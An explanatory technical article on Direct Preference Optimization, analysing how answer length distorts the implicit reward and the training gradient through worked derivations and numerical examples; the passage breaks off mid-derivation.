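# Response length and the implicit reward in Direct Preference Optimization: overestimation, underestimation and how to test for them

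## What the implicit reward is and what it would mean for it to be wrong

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgments and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model because the trained language model's probabilities, compared with those of the model it started from, already define a score for every answer, called the implicit reward.

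*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that developers can use the implicit reward beyond DPO training, as a reward function in its own right. They can also break it into token-level rewards for a further round of training. If it credits answers for length alone, anything built on it will have the same fault. But saying that it gives length too much credit requires a standard for the right amount, and there are several.

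### From preference pairs to a loss

DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt x and two answers, one of which an annotator (a person or another model) has marked as better. In papers, y_w is the chosen ("winning") answer and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one. Training also needs a reference model, π_ref, usually one already fine-tuned on good example answers. DPO trains a copy of this model, π_θ, and leaves the original unchanged for comparison.

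To turn choices into numbers, DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, an account of paired comparisons from 1952. Every answer has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that an annotator prefers y_1 to y_2 depends only on the difference:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equivalently, the reward difference is the log-odds of the choice, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). At a difference of 0, annotators choose each answer half the time. At a difference of 1, they choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and at a difference of 2, 88%. Real annotators do not quite behave this way. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and systematic disagreement between annotators.

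The second ingredient is the goal of training, which DPO takes over from reinforcement learning. The model should earn a high average reward without straying far from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) over the model's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a small β permits large departures. The 2023 paper used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

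This problem has an exact solution. Take the reference model's probabilities and reweight them by reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the objective for a given prompt becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum.

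Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible string. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Both answers carry the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is to put the model in training in place of π_opt and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

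loss = −log σ(Δ), averaged over the pairs, where

Δ = β log(π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))

Each of the two terms in Δ is the implicit reward of one answer, and Δ itself is the reward margin. Papers differ in how they use the term "implicit reward". *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the score of a single answer, the sense that fits the derivation, while *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for Δ.

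The derivation assumes that Z(x) is finite. Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, observes that Z(x) may not exist if answer length is unbounded and the reward does not decay with length. A rough calculation shows that even a small increase in reward per token can be enough. Suppose the reference model stops with the same probability after every token and writes 200 tokens on average. With β = 0.1, Z(x) is infinite if the reward rises by more than about 0.0005 per token, because e^(r/β) then grows faster than the probability of long answers shrinks. Capping answer length removes the problem in practice. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, a variant of DPO for biased annotators, include a finite Z(x) as a condition in their theorem.

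### The reward as a sum over tokens

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and closes it with a special end-of-answer token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and everything before it. As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, spell out, the product includes a factor for ending where the answer ends. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so

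implicit reward of y = β · Σ_t log(π_θ(y_t | x, earlier tokens)/π_ref(y_t | x, earlier tokens))

Both models score each token after the same prefix, which *TLRS-DPO* (2026) makes explicit in its version of the formula. The terms in the sum are the token log-ratios. A token log-ratio is positive if training has made the token more likely and negative if training has made the token less likely.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same sum differently, treating every token as a separate action and the end-of-answer token as the step into a terminal state. The value of the starting state, roughly the reward the model can expect from the prompt onwards, takes the place of Z(x) and cancels between the two answers. The paper also shows that, at the optimum, β times a token's log-ratio equals the reward for that token plus the change it causes in the value of the state.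 A token that adds a little reward but lowers the value of the state by more therefore gets a negative score.

A trained model can favour longer or shorter answers by changing only the probability of the end-of-answer token, leaving the relative probabilities of all other tokens the same. For example, after every token the reference model might end the answer with probability 1% and the trained model with probability 0.5%. Each ordinary token then has a log-ratio of log(0.995/0.99), about 0.005, and the end token has log(0.5), about −0.69. With β = 0.1, an answer of 50 ordinary tokens gets an implicit reward of about −0.04 and an answer of 400 gets about 0.13, regardless of their content. The longer answer gets a higher reward because each ordinary token adds a small bonus for not ending the answer.

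In a real model, the probability of stopping depends on the text so far, so the end token's log-ratio varies between answers and dropping it would change the margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore counts any scored end-of-turn token in an answer's length.

### Log-ratios and KL divergence

The KL divergence between the trained and the reference model is the average log-ratio over answers that the trained model produces. As Amini and colleagues note, this average is never negative, while the log-ratio of a single answer can have either sign. Much of the writing on length and DPO uses the term "KL divergence" differently. Lu and colleagues, for instance, describe the margin as the discrepancy between a "chosen KL divergence" and a "rejected KL divergence", meaning the log-ratios of the two answers.

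A model with only two possible answers illustrates the difference. If the reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the log-ratios are 0.18 and −0.22, while the KL divergence is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02.

The loose usage would do little harm if the answers in preference pairs came from the trained model, but they come from a fixed dataset. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* function estimates KL divergence from sampled tokens, and according to its documentation, the result no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction if the tokens come from any source other than the trained model. So a true statement about KL divergence does not carry over to the log-ratio of an answer in a dataset. For example, the 2023 DPO paper mentions in a footnote that the divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the divergences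 at each step. Each of those divergences is zero or more, but the token log-ratios of a rejected answer may well all be negative.

### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no Bradley-Terry probability. It doesn't change the optimal model either, because Z(x) absorbs the addition. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves both facts for any added amount that depends only on the prompt. It also proves that among rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). DPO therefore loses no generality by learning a reward of that form, but the form sets the zero point of the scale arbitrarily. The trained model's probabilities must add up to one, so it cannot raise the implicit reward of some answers without lowering that of others.

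An implicit reward of 1.2 for one answer therefore cannot be called too high or too low on its own. An error can show only in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, when the longer answer's lead over the shorter one is larger or smaller than it would be under some standard. Comparing long answers to some prompts with short answers to others is risky, because the unknown β log Z(x) varies from prompt to prompt and may correlate with length.

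### Three standards of error

The most natural standard is quality: the margin should equal the true difference in how good the two answers are. Ferrara and colleagues give this a precise form. In their model each answer has a latent reward, and an annotator acts on a perceived reward, which is the latent reward plus a personal bonus for some attribute such as a signature, Markdown formatting or length. Only the latent part counts as quality. (Whether preference labels can separate the two parts is a further problem.)

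A longer answer may be better because it contains more. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, therefore aims for length alone to cause no difference in reward when correctness is held fixed, rather than for global length neutrality. The study uses grade-school math problems, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. Most prompts have no measure of quality as clear as correctness is for these problems.

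A less ambitious standard is the annotators' log-odds. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, the margin should be about 1, whatever their reasons. Minimizing the DPO loss pushes the margin toward this standard, and would meet it exactly with unlimited data and a model that could represent any distribution over answers. Actual models can't represent every distribution, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the nearest reward the model can express, giving more weight to comparisons that occur more often in the data.

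In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable parameter, which can raise the first answer's implicit reward only by lowering the second's equally. If nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third, training fits that difference of 1 and so puts the first answer 2 points above the second, even though the first answer's true reward is 1 point lower and none of the labels is wrong.

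There are also two practical difficulties. First, many datasets have only one label per pair. For such a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the pair alone does not keep the margin finite. Second, the annotator is often a language model. Malladi distinguishes the reward behind people's choices from the reward behind such a model's choices, and says that her derivation cannot link the two.

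Other papers compare the margin with what it would be if both answers were the same length. Lu and colleagues call the reward "comparable" when the two answers have the same number of tokens, and treat departures from it as error. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) similarly replaces the sum of token log-ratios with their mean, on the grounds that a summed margin partly reflects length. This standard is the easiest to apply, because it needs the two models but no further judgments. It is also the least settled, because there are several ways to make lengths equal. Lu and colleagues consider both multiplying the difference of the per-token means by the average length of the two answers and summing over an equally large random sample of tokens from each.

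An invented pair of answers can be used to compare the standards. The chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.06 per token, and the rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of 0.04. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 1.2 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.8. Suppose that 73% of annotators prefer the longer answer, which gives log-odds of about 1.0, and that half of this comes from better content and half from a preference for length.

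| Standard | Difference it gives | Margin of 0.8 is |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.5 | too high by 0.3 |
| Annotators' log-odds | 1.0 | too low by 0.2 |
| Equal length (means × average length) | 0.3 | too high by 0.5 |

Sampling 100 tokens from each answer would give an average of 0.2 in the last row. The same model, on the same pair, has overestimated the longer answer by two of the three standards and underestimated it by the third. All the figures are positive, so a test that checks only whether the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer first would find no problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that length features can distort the size of the reward without changing the ranking.

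The direction of an error also depends on whether it refers to the margin or to a single answer. Lu and colleagues are referring to the margin when they write that DPO overestimates rewards if the chosen answer is longer and underestimates them if it is shorter. In both cases, the longer answer gets too much reward.

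## How length changes the sum of token log-ratios

Lu and colleagues gave the usual explanation of how length distorts the implicit reward. Most earlier work had attributed the wordiness of DPO models to the data, because annotators tend to choose the longer answer. Lu and colleagues argue that the loss adds to the problem. When the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, it contributes many more terms to the margin, which they think makes the reward too high. When the chosen answer is shorter, it contributes fewer terms, and the reward is too low even if the answer is better. They consider this a fault of DPO in particular, since a separate reward model gives the whole answer one number instead of summing over its tokens.

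*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) still repeats the claim when explaining why DPO develops a length bias, and *Limite 1B* (2026) states that with a summed reward "the margin grows with the number of tokens". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues the opposite, noting that each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so a long answer has a lower total than a short one. It warns that DPO may therefore lean towards shorter answers when the chosen answers are much longer than the rejected ones.

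That argument leaves out the reference model. A 200-token answer might have a log-probability of −300 under the reference model and −296 under the trained model. Its log-ratio is +4, because the subtraction cancels the large negative total that depends on length. Before training, the two models are identical, so every answer has a log-ratio of zero, whatever its length. The guide's reasoning applies to objectives that sum plain log-probabilities without a reference model.

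Lu and colleagues' argument has a different gap. Extra terms raise a sum only if they are positive, and log-ratios can be negative. The paper calls an answer's log-ratio a "KL divergence", which makes this condition easy to miss because a true KL divergence is never negative.

### Splitting the margin

A little algebra shows how much depends on the sign. Let T_w and T_l be the numbers of tokens in the chosen and the rejected answer, and m_w and m_l their mean token log-ratios. Each answer's log-ratio is its length times its mean, so

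Δ/β = T_w m_w − T_l m_l

Now let T̄ = (T_w + T_l)/2 be the average length and m̄ = (m_w + m_l)/2 the average of the two means. Then

Δ/β = T̄(m_w − m_l) + m̄(T_w − T_l)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives back the first formula, because the cross terms T_w m_l and T_l m_w cancel. The equation therefore holds exactly for any models and data. The per-token term, T̄(m_w − m_l), is the difference between the two answers' average log-ratios per token, multiplied by their average length. The length term, m̄(T_w − T_l), agrees with the claim of Lu and colleagues when m̄ is positive. When both answers have become less likely than they were under the reference model, m̄ is negative and the effect reverses.

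The table shows this calculation for answers of 200 and 100 tokens. In every row the chosen answer's mean is 0.01 higher than the rejected answer's.

| Mean log-ratio, chosen / rejected | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Per-token term | Length term | Δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 / +0.01 | 200 / 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| +0.02 / +0.01 | 100 / 200 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −0.02 / −0.03 | 200 / 100 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −1 |
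| −0.02 / −0.03 | 100 / 200 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

When the mean log-ratios are positive, the longer chosen answer has a margin of 3 (before multiplying by β) and the shorter one has a margin of 0, as Lu and colleagues describe. When the means are negative, the longer chosen answer has a lower sum than the rejected answer, even though its mean log-ratio is higher, and the shorter chosen answer has a margin of 4.

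The statement in *Limite 1B* that the margin grows with the number of tokens can also describe what happens when both answers get longer. If both double in length and their mean log-ratios per token stay the same, both terms double, and so does the margin. In the first row, Δ/β would go from 3 to 6, and with β = 0.1 the implied probability of preferring the chosen answer would rise from 57% to 65%. This makes the model more confident without favouring the longer answer over the shorter one. Dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length, as *Limite 1B* does, removes this effect too. The averaged version that Lu and colleagues consider keeps it, because they multiply the difference between the means by the average length.

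When training has made the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, as one would naively expect of DPO, whether the margin counts as an overestimate or an underestimate can depend on the comparison used. Suppose the means are +0.01 and −0.03 and the lengths are again 200 and 100, so that Δ/β is 2 + 3 = 5. The per-token term is 150 × 0.04 = 6 and the length term is −1, so by this measure the longer chosen answer is underestimated. Lu and colleagues instead sample equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, here 100 from each. That gives 100 × 0.04 = 4 on average, which makes the margin of 5 an overestimate.

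The two corrections disagree because sampling cuts the longer answer to the length of the shorter, which removes the length gap times the longer answer's own mean log-ratio, here +0.01 per token. The averaged version removes the length gap times m̄, here −0.01 per token. The corrections agree on the direction of the error when the two answers' means have the same sign but can disagree when the signs differ, so even the equal-length standard does not always determine whether a margin is too high or too low.

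### Whether the per-token term measures quality

The per-token term, multiplied by β, is exactly the averaged margin of Lu and colleagues. Calling that term "quality" and the length term "bias" therefore assumes that the equal-length standard is the right one.

In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi spells out an assumption under which a per-token average would be the right thing to learn. She supposes that a language model labels the pairs and that its reward for an answer equals the answer's length times a per-token reward:

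r_LM(x, y) = |y| · r*(x, y)

Here |y| is the number of tokens and r* is the reward that developers want to maximise. Malladi cites Singhal and colleagues (2023), who found that for some models the reward grows linearly with length, which gives the assumption some support. If the assumption holds, dividing by length recovers r*. Malladi thinks length is probably irrelevant when the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, but that a longer answer may well carry more useful information when the aim is to be helpful. She offers no general rule for designing objectives. Her r* is a mean log-probability without a reference model, so the derivation applies to DPO's log-ratios only by analogy.

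One reason to doubt the assumption is that quality may depend on a few tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. Their DPO model's token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. They present this as a qualitative observation, but if it is typical, an average over all tokens is a poor measure of quality.

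Suppose a 200-token answer and a 50-token answer contain the same error. In each, the error contributes a log-ratio of −3 and all other tokens have log-ratios of zero. The summed rewards are equal, as they should be if the error is all that matters, but the means are −0.015 and −0.06. If the annotator chose the longer answer, the per-token term is 125 × 0.045, or about 5.6, and the length term is about −5.6. Both numbers result from dividing by length, so someone who read the per-token term as quality would wrongly conclude that the longer answer was much better and that DPO had penalised it for its length.

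### What sign to expect

The sign of an answer's log-ratio depends partly on which model wrote the answer. When the trained model writes the answers, the average sum of token log-ratios is KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). Each step adds a divergence of zero or more to this average, so the average running total cannot fall as the model adds tokens.

The average log-ratio has the opposite sign for answers written by the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive that it equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), and by the same step-by-step reasoning it cannot rise as the answer gets longer. The signs differ because the trained model more often writes the tokens that training made more likely, while the reference model still writes the tokens that training made less likely at their original rate. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the average log-ratio is +0.02 over the trained model's answers and −0.02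 over the reference model's.

*LaSeR* (2025), a paper on training models to score their own solutions, illustrates the positive case. It plots the running total of the log-ratio between Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B and the base model Qwen2.5-7B for 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote to a single competition mathematics problem. The total rises with the number of tokens in all 32, and longer solutions tend to have higher final totals. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B was trained with reinforcement learning, not DPO, but the expectation result holds for any two models. *LaSeR* concludes that the implicit reward is an unreliable guide to which solution is better, since wrong solutions to reasoning problems are generally longer than correct ones.

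The sum need not grow in proportion to length. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how far a Llama 3 model trained with repeated rounds of DPO diverged from its reference model at each token position. They used 1,000 instructions and estimated the divergence by sampling 1,000 tokens at every position. It was high for the first tokens and shrank considerably as the answer went on. They take this as evidence that the preference signal is mostly in the opening of an answer, and that later tokens largely follow from what the model has already written.

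Suppose, for example, that the first 50 tokens of any answer have a mean log-ratio of 0.05 and all later tokens have a mean of 0.005. The log-ratios then sum to 2.75 for a 100-token answer and 3.25 for a 200-token answer, an increase of 18%, while the mean per token falls from 0.0275 to about 0.016. When log-ratios follow this pattern, summing them slightly favours longer answers, whereas averaging them strongly favours shorter ones.

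### Comparing finished answers

The two expectation results describe running totals, so they do not establish whether longer finished answers have higher or lower log-ratios than shorter ones. The earlier example, in which training only halves the probability of stopping after each token, shows how much tracking a running total differs from comparing finished answers.

Over the reference model's answers, the average log-ratio is about −0.19, and the running total falls by about 0.002 per step on average. Longer answers nevertheless have higher log-ratios, because each ordinary token adds a small positive amount and the end token subtracts the same large amount from every answer. Sorting answers by final length selects, for each step before the last, only the cases in which the model did not stop. The average over a step also includes the cases in which it did stop, which have the large negative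 log-ratio.

This can be written exactly. Let P_θ(n) and P_ref(n) be the probabilities that the two models write an answer of n tokens. For an answer y of that length,

log-ratio of y = log(P_θ(n)/P_ref(n)) + log(π_θ(y | x, n)/π_ref(y | x, n))

The last term compares the two models only among answers of length n. Its average is at least zero over the trained model's answers of that length and at most zero over the reference model's. The term with P_θ(n) and P_ref(n) depends only on length. It is positive for lengths that the trained model produces more often than the reference model and negative for lengths it produces less often. If training has made the model wordier, this term is higher for long answers than for short ones, regardless of their source, and it raises the implicit reward as length increases. Differences in content can add to this effect or cancel it.

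The claim of Lu and colleagues is best supported when a model writes longer answers than its reference model and scores its own answers. The answers in preference pairs usually weren't written by the model that scores them.

### Falling implicit rewards in preference pairs

Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and then use the result as the reference model for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues reason that the chosen answers are then roughly what the reference model would write, so their average implicit reward should end up at −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_opt), which is below zero. Successful DPO training would therefore make the chosen answers less likely than they were at the start.

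In a test with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summarisation data, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both fell when the model was fine-tuned on the chosen answers before DPO, while the margin between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen answers stayed above zero.

The argument holds only if the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers, which limited fine-tuning achieves only roughly. It also concerns an average and does not predict what happens to the rejected answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises the KL argument as showing that DPO "inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response". The run without prior fine-tuning already showed that this claim is too strong.

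Later work has continued to observe the fall, though, and researchers now call it likelihood displacement or probability displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency of DPO to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and cites eleven papers for it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports only that both probabilities "often" decrease.

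The clearest recent figures come from Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, who trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They recorded the average log-probability of whole answers, which after the first epoch was about −247 for the chosen answers and −259 for the rejected. Since the reference model's log-probabilities are constant, the log-ratios changed from then on by the same amounts as the log-probabilities:

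| Change since epoch 1 | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| By epoch 100 | −33.3 | −75.6 | +42.3 |
| By epoch 1000 | −61.1 | −178.0 | +116.9 |

A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far more than anyone would use in practice, but most of the fall for the chosen answers came before epoch 100. The reference model was the starting checkpoint, so the fall doesn't seem to require fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

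*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. *SynPO* (2025) reports a joint decline in video captioning, particularly at higher learning rates.

Part of the reason is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Cho and colleagues map the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and find it lowest wherever the rejected answer's probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen answer's. In that setting, doubling the chosen answer's probability to 0.8 and leaving the rejected answer alone gives a Δ/β of 0.69. Halving the chosen answer's probability to 0.2 and cutting the rejected answer's to 0.001 gives 3.9. DPO's loss prefers the second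 outcome by a wide margin, although the chosen answer has become less likely. (Why training tends to go that way is a matter of the gradient, which the next section takes up.)

In the second outcome, the two answers together have lost about 0.3 of probability, which other answers must have gained. Cho and colleagues found that the combined probability of the two answers fell steadily during their DPO run as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes one explanation, the "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly all answers to the one that was already most likely under the model. This fits the expectation results, because the answers that gain probability have positive log-ratios and the trained model produces them more often, while the answers in the pairs can all have negative log-ratios.

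When both log-ratios in a pair are negative, m̄ is negative, and the effect is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues claim. Relative to the equal-length standard, the margin underestimates a longer chosen answer and overestimates a shorter one. Averages such as those of Sasaki and Sato do not show that both log-ratios are negative in every pair, and none of these papers reports m̄, which would require the length of each answer.

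Displacement does not always take the chosen answers' reward below zero. In *ACPO*, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3, a vision-language model, on about 320,000 pairs. The chosen answers' average implicit reward rose briefly and then sank to about +2, while the rejected answers' went to about −25. At these values m̄ is still negative unless the rejected answer is more than 12.5 times as long as the chosen one. But the two means have different signs, so the corrections of Lu and colleagues give opposite results when the chosen answer is longer. The margin is too low according to the averaged version and too high according to the sampled one. When the rejected answer is longer, both versions imply that its negative reward exaggerates the margin.

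The effect of length also depends on the training recipe. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers pushed their probability up towards 100% and that of the rejected answers down towards zero. Two models trained on the same pairs can therefore differ in the sign of the chosen answers' log-ratios, and so in whether an extra token in a chosen answer tends to raise or lower the margin.

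### Why long answers have more variable rewards

Length also affects how much the implicit reward varies by chance, because a sum of many fluctuating token log-ratios varies more than a sum of few. In the trained model's own answers, the deviations of token log-ratios from their expected values given the text so far are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If the deviation for a single token has a standard deviation of s, these deviations give the log-ratio of T tokens a standard deviation of about s√T. They give the mean log-ratio a standard deviation of about s/√T, which falls with length.

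With s = 0.2, the summed log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2 for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 400-token answer. Suppose the sum is normally distributed with mean zero at both lengths. About 2% of the short answers and 16% of the long ones will then have a log-ratio above 4, and the same percentages will fall below −4. Anyone who samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest implicit reward will therefore pick long answers too often, even if m̄ is zero.

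The extra variation makes the ranking of a pair less reliable if the better answer's advantage stays fixed as length increases, but not if the advantage grows in proportion to length. For two answers of 100 tokens each, with s = 0.2 and a true advantage of 0.01 per token for the better one, the difference between the sums has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.8. The better answer therefore has the higher sum about 64% of the time. At 400 tokens each, the expected difference is 4 and the standard deviation is 5.7, which raises that probability to 76%. But if the advantage comes from a single fact and stays at 1 regardless of length, the probability at 400 tokens is only 57%.

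Lu and colleagues argue for sampling tokens partly because averaging removes the variance among them. Two random samples of equal size keep that variance, they argue, and give both answers the same number of terms. However, the margin then also depends on which tokens are sampled.

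## How length changes the training gradient

Length affects training as well as scoring, because every token in a pair helps determine how the model changes. Training uses gradient descent, which at each step computes the gradient (the derivatives of the loss with respect to all the model's parameters) and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

For one pair, the loss is −log σ(Δ), and its derivative with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ). The reference model never changes, so only the trained model's log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of Δ. The chain rule then gives

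gradient = −βσ(−Δ) · (g_w − g_l)

Here g_w is the gradient of log π_θ(y_w | x), a sum with one term per token of the chosen answer, and g_l is the corresponding sum for the rejected answer. If the two answers start with the same words, the terms for those words cancel.

The factor βσ(−Δ) is the pair's weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that all tokens of both answers share it. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that σ(−Δ) is 1/2 for every pair at the start of training, when all margins are zero, and falls as the margin grows. It is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3.

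*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) calculates how a single token contributes to the gradient. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a token in the chosen answer has probability p, the gradient pushes its logit up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to that token's probability. For tokens in the rejected answer, the directions reverse. An improbable token gets a stronger push than a probable one, but 1 − p never exceeds 1.

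### More terms, less weight

Before the first step all pairs have the same weight, so length affects the gradient only through the token terms. Suppose one parameter raises or lowers the logit of the end-of-answer token equally at every position, and the model currently stops with probability 1% at each position. The derivative of an answer's log-probability with respect to this parameter is 1 − 0.01T, where T is the number of tokens, including the end token. For a pair with answers of 200 and 100 tokens, the derivatives are −1 and 0. If the annotator chose the longer answer, the first step lowers the parameter, which makes the model's answers longer, whereas choosing the shorter answer would raise the parameter by the same amount.

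At the start of training, these pushes cancel across a dataset if the length gaps average to zero. Raheja and Pochhi state that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity when the chosen answers are systematically longer, and in this example it does so only under that condition.

A longer chosen answer also tends to reduce its pair's weight sooner, because the pair's margin grows faster. Training on one pair with step size η raises its margin by about ηβ²σ(−Δ)‖g_w − g_l‖² per step, where ‖·‖ is the size of a vector. More token terms usually make g_w − g_l larger.

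Suppose two pairs train separately, and ‖g_w − g_l‖² stays constant for each pair but is twice as large for the pair with the longer chosen answer. At first, that pair's update is 41% larger than the other's. When the other pair reaches a margin of 1.5, the pair with the longer chosen answer has a margin of about 2.2, and its update is 21% smaller than the other's.

With unlimited labels and a model flexible enough to fit every pair, the margin would converge to the annotators' log-odds regardless of response length, and token counts would affect only the speed and path of training. But actual runs are short, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends a single pass over the data, so the path can matter a lot.

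### Whether overestimated pairs contribute more

In the DPO update, the weight on g_w − g_l is βσ(−Δ), which falls as the margin Δ rises. Lu and colleagues give the weight as Δ itself, and hold that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the update and so make verbosity worse. A larger margin would mean a larger update if the weight were Δ, but training could then never start, because every margin is zero at the beginning. A pair that the model ranked wrongly would also push it further in the wrong direction.

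A pair with answers of 200 and 100 tokens has 300 token terms whichever answer the annotator chose, so the number of terms does not support the claim. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of g_w − g_l but leaves its size unchanged, so only the weight can make the gradient larger under one labeling than the other.

In the earlier example with 200 and 100 tokens and β = 0.1, positive mean log-ratios gave a margin of 0.3 when the chosen answer was longer and 0 when it was shorter, so σ(−Δ) is 0.43 and 0.50. The pair with the longer chosen answer, whose margin is overestimated, therefore gets about 15% less weight. With negative mean log-ratios, the margins were −0.1 and 0.4, so σ(−Δ) is 0.52 and 0.40. Here the pair with the longer chosen answer gets more weight, and its margin is underestimated by the equal-length standard.

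So the weight counteracts errors of this kind. When extra tokens raise the reward, pairs with short chosen answers gain influence, which pushes the model towards shorter answers. When extra tokens lower it, pairs with long chosen answers gain influence. Lu and colleagues describe a feedback in which the margin's dependence on length makes a model wordier still. This could happen in the second case, though for the opposite reason to the one they give.

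### Why both answers can become less likely

The gradient also explains how DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer. A small step on one pair changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: ηβσ(−Δ) · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

rejected: −ηβσ(−Δ) · (‖g_l‖² − g_w·g_l)

The dot product g_w·g_l is positive if a change that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely. We would expect this for two similarly worded answers to the same prompt. If the dot product exceeds ‖g_w‖², training against the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability more than training towards the chosen answer raises it, and both answers become less likely.

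Length can tip the balance because an answer with more tokens tends to have a larger gradient. Suppose that the longer answer's gradient has size 2, the shorter answer's has size 1, and their dot product is 1.2. Leaving out the common factor ηβσ(−Δ), one step has these effects:

| Longer answer | Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | Change in Δ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
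| Chosen | +2.8 | +0.2 | 2.6 |
| Rejected | −0.2 | −2.8 | 2.6 |

The margin grows equally in both rows, but both answers become more likely in the first and less likely in the second. If this is the first training step, these changes equal the log-ratios. The average per-token log-ratio m̄ is then positive when the chosen answer is longer and negative when the rejected answer is longer, so the length term m̄(T_w − T_l) adds to the margin in both cases. By the equal-length standard, training on this pair alone would overestimate the chosen answer even when it is shorter, contrary to what Lu and colleagues predict. In a real run, steps on thousands of other pairs also change these log-ratios, and their combined effect may be quite different.

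### The argument from answer probabilities

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer another explanation of why DPO makes models wordy. They treat the loss as a function of the two answer probabilities, π_θ(y_w | x) and π_θ(y_l | x), and differentiate with respect to each. In the notation used here, the derivatives are

with respect to π_θ(y_w | x): −βσ(−Δ)/π_θ(y_w | x)

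with respect to π_θ(y_l | x): βσ(−Δ)/π_θ(y_l | x)

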